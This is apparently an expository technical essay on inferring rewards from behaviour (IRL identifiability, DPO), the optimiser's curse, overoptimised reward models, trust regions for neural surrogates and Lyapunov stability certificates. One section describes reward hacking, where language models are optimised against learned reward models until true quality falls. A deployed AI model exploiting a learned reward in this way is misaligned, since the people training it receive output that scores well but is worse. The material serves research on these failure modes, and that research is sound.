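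Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much freedom remains for an agent that also values some randomness in its actions. For any function v of the states, the reward

r(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

produces the observed policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s and λ is the weight on randomness. With ten states and three actions, a reward consists of 30 numbers. The policy fixes only 20 of them, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the other ten are free.

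They also prove that observing the same agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, identifies the reward up to a constant. In the hallway, a discount factor of 0.5 would make going left worth 5 under the kitchen reward but still 9 under the other reward. A person who sometimes picks the worse door would then pick it more often under the kitchen reward.

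How much can be inferred from the data also depends on the expert's mistakes. An expert who never errs shows that A is better than B, but not by how much. *Boltzmann rationality*, a common model of imperfect choice, assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In its simplest form, someone who picks A over B 88% of the time values A 2 points more. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) classifies what cannot be determined about a reward from many kinds of data, even with an unlimited supply of each.

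They find that the ambiguity is mostly harmless if the system only has to find a best policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they reveal only how the options rank. For example, the rewards (10, 1, 0) and (10, 9, 0) rank A, B and C identically. But an even gamble between A and C is worth 5 under both, which is more than B's value of 1 under the first reward and less than its value of 9 under the second.

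A reward that fits data from one environment may be wrong in another. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that may depend on the next state as well as the action. They prove that wherever the new environment responds differently to an action, the learned reward can take any value and still fit the old data. This holds for every kind of data that depends only on the long-run values of actions. The result relies on the reward's dependence on the next state, so it doesn't apply directly to simpler rewards, although the hallway example shows that those can fail too.

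A system that only imitates the expert avoids much of the problem. If it takes each action in each state as often as the expert does, it earns the same total under every possible reward. Accordingly, in their 2004 paper on *apprenticeship learning*, Abbeel and Ng don't claim to recover the expert's true reward. The ambiguity matters when the system must make a choice the expert never faced, such as between B and C.

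### Wrong assumptions about the person

Everything so far assumes that the model of the expert's behaviour is correct. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications.

Suppose a person can have 6 points now or 10 points one step later, and discounts the future by a factor of 0.5. The later outcome is then worth 5 to them, 1 point less than the immediate one, so they usually take the 6. An analyst knows that the immediate outcome is worth 6 and correctly infers the difference of 1 from how often the person chooses it, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9. Solving 6 − 0.9r = 1 for the later outcome's reward, r, gives 5.56 instead of 10. The analyst concludes that the later outcome is worse, and a system that uses this estimate and can provide either outcome immediately will provide the 6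 points, although the person would prefer the 10.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how errors in the analyst's model of a person's behaviour affect the inferred reward. Let g be how the person actually turns a reward into behaviour, and let f be the analyst's model of it. If the person's true reward is R, an analyst with unlimited data finds a reward R′ for which f(R′) equals the observed behaviour g(R). The model f is robust to g, up to an error ε, if R′ is always within ε of R.

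The distance between two rewards should not depend on their scale, since doubling a reward changes all its numbers but no decisions. The measure removes the parts of each reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies, rescales what is left to length 1, and takes half the distance between the results. It is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in exactly the opposite order.

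They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, under Boltzmann rationality, a person who values A 0.004 points above B picks A 50.1% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference picks it 49.9% of the time. So a shift of 0.2 percentage points in behaviour, whatever its cause, moves the inferred reward from one end of the scale to the other.

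This near-tie also exaggerates the danger, because a person who is nearly indifferent between the options loses little from the wrong choice, and the measure doesn't account for the size of that loss. The theory shows how large the errors can get, not how large they typically are with human data. Still, the discounting example has the same kind of reversal with 4 points at stake.

Analysts can also be wrong about which options the person had. If somebody took B because A was sold out, an analyst who thinks A was available will infer that B is better. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which such mistakes were sometimes catastrophic. Learning the model of behaviour from the data along with the reward does not easily solve the problem. Skalse and Abate also cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring the simplest joint explanation cannot recover both the model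 and the reward from a single dataset.

### More data and the same wrong answer

Real decisions are noisy, so often no reward makes all of them optimal, and the solver has to find the one that fits them best. Convex formulations of this problem are popular because solvers find their global optimum quickly. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) proved that two of these formulations are statistically inconsistent, meaning that their estimates settle on a wrong value as the data grow.

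In one of their tests, a decision-maker chooses x between −1 and 1 to minimise (θ + u)·x. The signal u varies between −1 and 1 and is known each time, while θ has to be inferred. Its true value is 1, so the best choice is always x = −1, and the analyst sees that choice plus random noise. The table shows the average error in the estimate of θ:

| Method | 10 observations | 100 observations | 1,000 observations |
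|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed optimality conditions (convex) | 0.869 | 0.826 | 0.817 |
| Relaxed variational inequality (convex) | 0.555 | 0.489 | 0.478 |
| Distance to the predicted decision (not convex) | 0.262 | 0.021 | 0.001 |

Both convex methods measure how far each observed decision falls short of optimal. Aswani and colleagues attribute the bias to this measure, because noise shifts the decision, while the methods measure the effect of that shift on the objective and the constraints. With a smaller θ, changing most decisions affects the objective less, so the same noise produces a smaller measured error.

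The size of the bias can be worked out for a simple loss that squares each shortfall in the objective and counts it as zero if noise makes the decision look better than optimal. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as in the test, the average loss with unlimited data is about

[0.5(1 + θ)³ + 5(1 − θ)³] / 6.

This loss is 0.67 at the true value of 1 but only 0.38 at θ = 0.52, where it is smallest. The resulting error of 0.48 almost exactly matches the variational inequality method's error with 1,000 observations. A solver that minimises this loss to proven optimality will return 0.52, and more data will only make it do so more reliably.

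The bias is sometimes smaller. In another test, the method with relaxed optimality conditions had an error of 0.024 after 1,000 observations, compared with 0.006 for the consistent method.

The consistent formulation compares the observed decisions with the ones that θ predicts. It is NP-hard, and Aswani and colleagues solve it by trying a grid of values, which is practical for up to four or five unknowns. For larger problems, they average out the noise across similar situations and then apply a convex method. This approach is also consistent, but under stronger assumptions.

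Later research has found further limits. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) says it is unknown whether a small shortfall in the objective guarantees accurate predictions of decisions, and proposes another loss that has guarantees. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves that its estimates converge to the true best decision when the noise averages out to zero. If the records contain only permitted decisions, noise near the boundary of the permitted set can only point inward, so it may not average out to zero and the estimate may converge to a different decision. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) notes that two recent error bounds assume the observed decisions were optimal.

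### Reward learning without a reward model

Developers of language models often learn from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. In the two-step method, they fit a reward model to the choices, using Boltzmann rationality. They then train the language model π to earn a high average reward without moving too far from a reference model π₀. A factor β sets the price of moving away. For a given prompt, this training problem has an exact solution:

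π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where y is an answer and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves this formula for the reward:

r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z.

People's choices depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, and Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The developers can therefore put the language model's probabilities into the formula for those choices and train on the comparisons without a reward model.

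DPO is an exact reformulation of the two-step method if training reaches the optimum and three conditions hold. The reference model must give every answer some probability, the comparisons must determine every reward difference, and the language model must be able to represent the solution for every reward the reward model could learn.

Suppose A, B and C are three answers with equal probability under the reference model, β is 1, people prefer A to B 88% of the time, and nobody has compared C with either. DPO then only requires A to be e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as B. The two-step method, with rewards of 1, −1 and 0 for A, B and C, gives C a probability of 24%. A model that gives C 90%, A 8.8% and B 1.2% scores equally well on DPO's objective. Both methods have reached their optimum, and the data don't determine which result is right.

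The condition on the language model can fail even with complete data. Suppose the true rewards are (1, −1, −10) and people have compared A with B and B with C many times. But A and C are worded so similarly that the language model can only raise or lower their probabilities together. Here are the results with unlimited data:

| Method | Share of A–B comparisons | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
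|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | Any | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| DPO | 10% | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| DPO | 90% | 44% | 12% | 44% |

The reward model learns how bad C is, so the two-step method avoids A and C together. DPO has to compromise between the comparisons, and the result depends on how many there are of each kind. With mostly A–B comparisons, it produces the terrible answer 44% of the time.

In comparison data, the only evidence of how much better one response is than another is how often people choose the worse one. If A wins every comparison with B, DPO's measure of fit keeps improving as B's probability falls towards zero, whatever the value of β. With a reward model whose scores are capped, the fitted difference would stay finite.

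Dong lists one attempt to reduce the dependence on the mix of data. This version of DPO, by Xu and colleagues, trains against the worst distribution of preferences within a set distance of the observed one. It should help when the comparisons come in the wrong proportions. But if the distance only allows existing comparisons to be reweighted, training still provides no information about answers that nobody compared.

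### Keeping every reward that fits

A program can keep the whole set of rewards that fit the data instead of picking one. Kim and colleagues do this for experts who make mistakes. The user sets a limit on how far from optimal each expert might be, and the program keeps the rewards under which every expert stays within that limit. The limits are linear constraints, and each new expert can only shrink the set.

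Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that fits one probabilistic model to all the data, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. But they still needed a tie-break to get a single reward out of the set, so they chose the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad.

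Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, choose a policy without committing to one reward. The *regret* of a policy under a given reward is the highest total any policy could earn minus the total this policy earns. They look for the policy whose largest regret, over all rewards in the set, is as small as possible. If that largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whichever reward in the set is the true one.

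For the choice between B and C, suppose all rewards lie between −10 and 10. Since A is worth at least 2 more than B, B is worth at most 8.

| What is known | Largest regret of B | Largest regret of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A was chosen over B | 20 | 18 | C |
| The user also says that C is worth less than 0 | 10 | 18 | B |

Minimising regret doesn't prevent the original mistake, because a system that must pick one outcome still picks C. But it also reports that the choice could be wrong by up to 18 points, which the single reward (1, −1, 0) doesn't show. Regan and Boutilier use this information to decide what to ask the user. They ask questions of the form "is this reward at least b?", and here one answer is enough to change the choice to B. Comparing worst-case rewards instead of regrets wouldn't have helped, because both outcomes could be worth −10 before and after the question.

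Computing the policy alternates between two steps. A planner solves a linear program for the policy with the smallest maximum regret over a short list of rewards. An adversary then searches the whole set for the reward that gives this policy the largest regret. If that regret is larger than the planner's value, the reward joins the list and the planner solves again. When the two values are equal, the policy is optimal. Until then, the planner's value is only a lower bound on the smallest achievable maximum regret, because the list contains only some of the rewards.

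The adversary's problem multiplies unknown rewards by the unknown frequencies of a rival policy, so it isn't linear. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a MILP. A 0-1 variable for each action in each state records the rival's choices, and big-M constraints link those choices to their values. They calculate the constants from the best and worst possible rewards. As in network verification, a constant that was too small could exclude the worst case and produce a false guarantee.

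In their experience the method needs few rounds, but each one can take a lot of computation. A 20-by-20 grid with five actions would need 2,000 binary variables, and the adversary must solve its MILP again each round. To save time, they drop the whole-number requirement and use whatever reward the relaxed problem returns. That reward belongs to the set but may not be the worst one in it, so the regret calculated from it is again only a lower bound. This bound is good enough for choosing the next question, but it can't guarantee a limit on the regret.

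The exact method's guarantee also assumes that the environment's dynamics are known and that the user answers correctly. Regan and Boutilier warn that people may confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, for example by rating a hallway highly because it leads to the kitchen. Their method doesn't correct for this. The most important assumption is that the set of possible rewards contains the true one. If a wrong discount factor or an unnoticed empty shelf has excluded it, the true regret can exceed the proven maximum.

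## What happens when a solver optimises a learned model to the limit?

A learned reward can fit its data perfectly and still be wrong about options that nobody compared. A system that chooses between familiar options may never run into the error, but a program that searches every option for the highest score probably will. Exact solvers search more thoroughly than any heuristic. This helps in verification, because the network being tested is the system that runs, so the worst output the solver finds is one the system can actually produce. When the network only approximates something else, such as people's preferences or a chemical plant, the solver may just find the option that the network overestimates most.

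### The optimiser's curse

Suppose every option in a set is worth 0, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the option with the highest estimate has the most favourable error, so its estimate is too high. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces the name of this effect, the *optimiser's curse*, to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

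*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the expected overestimate of the chosen option's value as the standard deviation of the model's errors times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, where N is the number of options. The last two columns of the table below are for options whose true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Options searched | All worth 0: winner's estimate | All worth 0: winner's true value | Values vary: winner's estimate | Values vary: winner's true value |
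|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

If a learned model estimates the values of 1,000 worthless options with independent standard normal errors, a heuristic that picks the highest estimate among 10 of them overstates the value of its choice by about 1.5 on average. An exact solver that considers all 1,000 overstates the value of its choice by about 3.2, even though it correctly proves that no option has a higher estimate.

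The error does no harm if the analyst only wants a good option, because all the options are equally good. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that someone who wants to minimise regret cares only about true outcomes. But the error matters when checking a safety limit, because the check depends on the value itself. If the numbers are predicted margins below a pressure limit, the solver reports a margin of 3.2 when there is none.

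When the options' true values vary as much as the model's errors, half of the top-scoring option's lead is real. A better search then finds a better option, but the model's overestimate of its value also grows.

A better search doesn't widen the gap if every option has the same error, since that error can't affect the ranking. If no error can exceed δ, the gap can't exceed δ, by the margin rule. The gap also disappears, on average, if the analyst corrects the estimates for luck before choosing. In the last two columns, halving every estimate would give the winner of 1,000 an estimate of 2.3, which is right on average. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a general version of this fact in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If each estimate is the expected true reward given the data, the chosen option's expected reward equals its expected estimate, however thorough the search.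 This correction requires knowing how the true values and the errors vary.

A better search can also make the outcome worse. Suppose the analyst adds one familiar option with a known value of 2 to the worthless ones. With 10 worthless options, the familiar one has the highest estimate 79% of the time, so the expected true value of the choice is about 1.6. With 100, it is chosen only 10% of the time, and the expected value drops to 0.2. With 1,000, it is almost never chosen.

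The problem remains even when models are accurate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) surveys 55 papers that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two of those papers evaluated the decisions with a model's predictions. The study then simulates the placement of refugees in cities, using data in which no placement policy could raise employment above the level achieved by random placement. The usual model-based evaluation still reported gains of about 60%, similar to the 22–75% in published studies.

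Training a second model on separate data to evaluate the decisions doesn't solve this. Both models can have the same bias, for instance because the penalties that keep them simple pull estimates towards zero where data are scarce. The simulation doesn't show that the published gains were false, and one of the original teams has since established gains with a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes.

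### Overoptimised reward models

Reward models for language models are a well-measured case. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of the labels. They then optimised a language model against the small models and tracked the large model's score as the "true" reward.

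One of their two methods was best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. The other was reinforcement learning. In both cases, the true reward rose at first and later fell while the learned score kept rising. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. With d as its square root, these formulas fitted the results:

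best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Under this formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance.

Simple noise can't explain the fall, because when errors are normally distributed and don't depend on the true value, a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value, as in the last two columns of the table. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

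Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the result. Aouad and colleagues derived one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

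σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data reveal nothing about the other answers, so the best possible choice is the best of about 2pM random draws. That maximum grows as slowly as the winning estimates in the table.

The experiments tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to √log M plus a constant, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the sharply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. If the gain is proportional to √log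 M, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

The rule also suggests stopping when K is about log(pM). For best-of-n, this means n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Stopping earlier wastes data, and continuing further risks the fall that Gao and colleagues saw.

Both experiments used a reward model as the judge, so they leave out any mismatch between people's labels and what people actually want.

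### Networks that stand in for a process

*Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) defines constraint learning as embedding a trained model in an optimisation problem. The model, called a *surrogate*, replaces a constraint or objective that nobody can write down or that takes too long to compute. If the surrogate is a ReLU network, the solver uses the same encoding as a verifier.

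Suppose a process yields 10x − x² at a setting x between 0 and 10, but the engineer has only three measurements: 9 at x = 1, 16 at x = 2 and 21 at x = 3. The best-fitting straight line, 6x + 3.33, is within 0.67 of all three. A solver that maximises this line over the whole range proves that the line is highest at x = 10. The line predicts a yield of 63.3 there, but the true yield is 0, the lowest in the range.

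A straight line always reaches its maximum at an edge of the range. More generally, *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) notes that solutions often lie at the extremes of what the constraints allow, where the model may not be valid. *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a solver searched for the wine with the highest predicted score. The solution combined high acidity with a high pH, although more acidic wines in the data had a lower pH, as expected from chemistry.

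They also measured the damage on seven test functions with known minimums. For each function, they trained networks on ten sets of 1,000 noisy points and had a solver minimise the networks' outputs. The table shows the average true value of each function at the points the solver chose, where lower is better. The last column gives the results when the solver had to stay near the training data.

| Function | True minimum | Best training point | Network's optimum | Network's optimum near the data |
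|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beale | 0 | 2 | 2,384 | 9 |
| Peaks | −6.55 | −4.95 | −6.30 | −6.32 |
| Griewank | 0 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Powell | 0 | 110 | 9,026 | 107 |
| Quintic | 0 | 236 | 5,069 | 81 |
| Qing | 0 | 54 | 2,226 | 48 |
| Rastrigin | 0 | 63 | 238 | 121 |

On six of the seven functions, the unrestricted optimum was worse than the best training point. The test was hard because the noise varied as much as the functions themselves.

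Engineers see the same effect with better models. *HFORD* (2026), a paper on chip component design, calls this an "optimization illusion": the surrogate predicts almost no error at the chosen design, but a full electromagnetic simulation shows a large one, even if the surrogate was accurate on test data. The effect isn't always severe. In *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026), three cases had larger gaps between surrogate and physics, mainly near or beyond the edge of the training data, but their solutions were still close to the optimal region and made good starting points for refinement.

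### Pruned surrogates

Solvers often can't finish optimising a large surrogate, so engineers prune it first. *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Lastrucci, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 1,000 networks with about 10,000 to 200,000 parameters each. Pruning made solving 10 to 10,000 times faster, with the largest gains on the largest networks.

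Part of the gain comes from having fewer variables, including 0-1 variables. Pruning also tightens the big-M bounds. Lastrucci and colleagues prove that setting weights to zero never widens the bounds from interval arithmetic. Retraining afterwards could widen them, but in the experiments they stayed much tighter than before pruning. In the largest deep networks, the average gap between a unit's upper and lower bounds was about 10 billion before pruning, and the most effective method shrank it by up to ten orders of magnitude.

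The chemical case is a reformer that turns natural gas, steam and air into a hydrogen-rich gas. The solver chooses how much gas bypasses the reformer and the ratio of gas to steam. It maximises the share of hydrogen while keeping nitrogen at or below 34%. The solver often hit the two-hour limit on the larger unpruned networks but took seconds or less on sufficiently pruned ones, most of which had an average prediction error below 1%.

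That error is an average over 300 test points, and the solver's optimum isn't a typical point. If the nitrogen limit restricts the solution, the solver will go to a predicted 34%, and a 1% relative error could put the true share at 34.3%. This is also a fairly easy case, since 2,500 data points for two inputs probably leave few gaps for the solver to exploit.

Pham and colleagues take solutions found with a pruned copy of a network and check them on the original. If the original is itself a surrogate, this doesn't test the solutions against the real process.

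### Keeping the solver near the data

A *trust region* is a constraint that keeps the solver close to the training data. Shi and colleagues compared several kinds on 210 problems, using linear and random-forest models as well as neural networks. The table shows how much of the distance between the unrestricted result and the true minimum each kind removed on average.

| Trust region | What it requires | Distance removed |
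|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Random splits of the data don't quickly isolate the point | 73.0% |
| One-class SVM, heuristic search | The point lies inside a learned boundary around the data | 64.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | The point is close to one of the best 10% of training points | 58.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | The point is within a set number of standard deviations of the data's centre | 46.2% |
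| Convex hull | The point is a weighted average of training points | 43.9% |
| Principal components | The point follows the main directions in which the data vary | 21.3% |

The isolation forest (last column of the previous table) beat the unrestricted solver on 194 of the 210 problems and lost on 15. It added little solving time, whereas an exact solver with the SVM region often hit the one-hour limit.

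A trust region excludes any better solution that lies outside the data. If the engineer with three measurements limits the search to between x = 1 and x = 3, the solver picks x = 3, where the true yield is 21. That is far better than 0 but below the maximum of 25.

For language models, a limit on the KL divergence serves the same purpose. When Gao and colleagues penalised this divergence during reinforcement learning, the penalty affected the true reward in the same way as stopping training earlier.

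### Ensembles and safety margins

Another remedy is to train several models and trust only what most of them support. This works if their errors are independent. Averaging four independent estimates of each of the 1,000 worthless options would cut the winner's overstatement from 3.2 to 1.6. But models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Lines through each pair of the engineer's three measurements predict yields of 56, 63 and 72 at x = 10, so all three lead to the same choice, which is the worst one. For reward models, Aouad and colleagues cite a study whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

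Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, tested ensembles on a chemical reactor that must produce a flow of at least 50. They solved 100 problems with different costs and checked each solution against the reactor's equations. Single models of every type met the true constraint in fewer than 90% of cases. Among ensembles of 5 to 50 models, only those made of neural networks came close to that rate. Ensembles also enlarge the problem, because the solver has to encode every model.

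Their own method adds a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the model is. A second model estimates the size u of the first model's error at each setting. On data kept aside for calibration, they divide each actual error by u and find the value q that about 90% of these ratios stay below. The solver may then choose a setting only if

predicted flow − q·u ≥ 50.

With q = 1.8, a predicted flow of 54 passes if u is 2, since 54 − 3.6 = 50.4, but fails if u is 3, since 54 − 5.4 = 48.6. The full method also checks an upper limit. It met the true constraint in at least 90% of cases with every type of model. With neural networks it was about 100 times faster than the ensembles, but the objective was about 7% worse.

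The guarantee assumes that, among settings that really meet the constraint, passing the check is unrelated to whether the calibrated range contains the true value. The optimiser's curse can break this assumption. Subtracting 1.28 from the estimates of the 1,000 worthless options gives a valid lower bound for about 900 of them. But the option with the highest estimate still has a lower bound of about 1.96, which is almost always wrong. Ovalle and colleagues found that the assumption approximately held in their experiments, but they acknowledge that it could fail if the solver tends to pick settings from regions where the calibration is poor.

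*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) instead calibrates the risk that the decision the solver returns will violate the true constraint. This risk is averaged over randomly drawn objectives, such as ones with different prices, so the risk for an unusual objective may be higher.

### Testing the optimum and refitting

The most direct remedy is to try the solver's choice on the real process and add the result to the data. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) describes a cautious version that uses the surrogate to choose each step and accepts the step only if it improves the true objective enough.

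Suppose the engineer starts at x = 3, moves by at most 1 at a time and refits the line after each test. Maximising the line leads to tests at x = 4, where the yield is 24, then x = 5, where it is 25, and then x = 6, where it falls back to 24. The engineer stays at 5, having found the true maximum in three tests, although the line is a poor model of the whole range.

This procedure loses the solver's guarantee of a global optimum, because the engineer could stop at a low peak if the process has several. It also requires tests on the real process, which can be expensive or dangerous. If x were a pressure that could burst a vessel, the engineer could not safely test x = 10, and would need a separate argument that even a small increase was safe.

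Noisy tests can reintroduce the optimiser's curse. If an engineer tests 100 candidates once each and reports the best result, that result is probably too high, and only a fresh test of the winning candidate gives an unbiased figure.

For reward models, refitting means collecting new comparisons of the language model's current answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a total distance d into k rounds would add β·d·log k to the true reward, if α and β stay the same across rounds and the rounds' distances sum to d. The extra rounds would reduce losses from unfamiliar answers but not from ordinary noise in the reward model.

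## What does an exact stability certificate say about a physical system?

The engineer with the unknown process could test each new setting before moving on. A drone's controller picks a new command many times a second, too fast for its designer to test each one, so the designer wants a proof before the first flight that the drone will settle. Exact solvers can provide that proof, but only for the equations of motion, which may not describe the real drone accurately, just as a surrogate doesn't exactly match the real process.

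### A certificate for the wrong number

Control engineers call the machine being controlled the *plant*. The plant and its controller form a *closed loop* because each command changes the state that the controller reads next.

Let x be the distance from a target. Left alone, the plant multiplies x by a at each step, and the controller subtracts k times x:

x(t+1) = (a − k)·x(t).

With k = 2 and a = 1.2, each step multiplies x by −0.8, so x goes from 10 to −8, 6.4, −5.12 and so on toward the target. The distance |x| is a Lyapunov function for this loop because it is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and 20% smaller after every step.

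Now suppose the real plant has a = 0.9. Each step multiplies x by −1.1, so the state goes from 10 to −11 to 12.1 and keeps growing in magnitude without limit. This plant would have settled without the controller, but the controller overcorrects. The certificate is still correct for a plant with a = 1.2, but it does not apply to this one.

An exact check can cover a range of plants by searching for the worst a in an interval:

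| Assumed value of a | Worst a | Change in distance per step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1.2 | 1.2 | × 0.8 | Stable |
| 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.1 | × 0.9 | Stable |
| 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.9 | × 1.1 | Counterexample at a = 0.9 |

The search finds the failure as soon as the interval includes it, but nothing in the first two rows indicates it. Safety therefore depends on the interval, or *uncertainty set*, which the engineer has to justify with measurements. The wider interval also suggests a better design, since k = 1.2 works for every a between 0.2 and 2.2.

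When a system has several uncertain numbers, the worst case often lies at a corner of the uncertainty set. It always does if the next state depends linearly on those numbers and the Lyapunov function is convex. With ten uncertain numbers, there are 1,024 corners to check.

### Searching for a state where the function rises

A real motor can only push so hard. Suppose a is 1.2 and the controller commands a push of −x, but the motor can push by at most 1 in either direction. From x = 4 the state moves to 3.8, then 3.56, and eventually settles at the target. From x = 6 it moves to 6.2, then 6.44, because the motor is too weak to bring it back. The starting states from which a loop settles form its *region of attraction*, which here is everything between −5 and 5.

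Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, used a MILP to find such regions for neural controllers. They represented the controller, the Lyapunov function V and the plant as networks of leaky ReLUs (a variant with a small slope below zero), so one MILP can link all three with the usual big-M encoding. Within a box around the target, the solver maximises

V(next state) − V(state) + ε·V(state).

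If the maximum is 0, V falls by at least the fraction ε at every step from any state in the box except the target. If it is positive, the solver returns the state with the worst violation. For the weak motor, with V = |x| and ε = 0.04, the maximum is 0 in the box from −4 to 4. In the box from −6 to 6, the solver finds x = 6, where the expression is 6.2 − 6 + 0.24 = 0.44.

A second MILP checks that V is positive everywhere except at the target. A plain ReLU network would usually fail this check because it is a tilted plane near almost any point, so it would fall below zero on one side of the target. Dai and colleagues add a weighted sum of absolute distances from the target, which makes V bowl-shaped around it.

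When a candidate fails, its counterexamples help train the next one. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses each counterexample to cut away part of the set of remaining candidates, and proves that the loop ends after finitely many rounds if the valid functions occupy a nonzero volume in that set. The plants in the paper consist of linear pieces, so the solver checks the plant's own equations. Most machines are not piecewise linear, so their equations have to change before a MILP can handle them.

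### A hole around the target

Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from their check, so they warn that it "does not establish asymptotic stability of the origin", meaning it does not prove that the state converges to the target itself.

Suppose the weak motor doesn't respond to commands smaller than 0.1. From x = 0.05 the state drifts to 0.06, 0.072 and so on until it passes 0.1, and then the motor pushes it back to about 0.02. A check of all states from 0.1 outwards passes, although the state never comes to rest.

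That may be good enough for a drone, as long as the drift stays small. Here it does, since one step from inside the hole reaches at most 0.12. But the check outside the hole doesn't establish this. A controller could pass that check and still move the state a long way in one step from inside the hole, so the designer needs a separate bound on where such a step can lead.

A different kind of proof can also cover the states near the target that the solver's check leaves out. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for an iron ball held up by a magnet. The solver dReal checks the Lyapunov conditions away from the target. Close to the target, the paper linearises the closed loop and calculates its eigenvalues. Their real parts are all about −7.5 or lower, so small deviations die out. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear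 Systems* (2025) describes another method that covers every state in the verified region.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) say in *LLM2Cert* that existing benchmarks "routinely compromise the verification target". Some leave out the neighbourhood of the target state, some replace functions such as the cosine with truncated polynomials, and some accept results for a slightly loosened condition. Cao, Song and colleagues restated the conditions for 105 systems exactly and had a language model propose certificate functions, which SMT solvers and the proof checker Lean then tested. This produced complete proofs for 81 systems, including 22 for which SMT solvers alone could not finish the proof.

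### Jumping out of the checked region

A state can leave a box even if the Lyapunov function V decreases everywhere inside it. Dai and colleagues therefore found ρ, the smallest value of V on the box's boundary, and certified only the states inside the box where V is below ρ. A state that starts in this region and moves continuously can't leave the box, because V would have to rise to at least ρ at the boundary.

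A state that moves in discrete steps can jump over the boundary of the box. Suppose the box runs from −3 to 3 and V equals |x| inside it. V was trained only inside the box, but it happens to equal 1 at x = −5. If the plant jumps from 2 to −5, V falls from 2 to 1 and the check passes, even though the state is now outside the box, where nobody has checked V.

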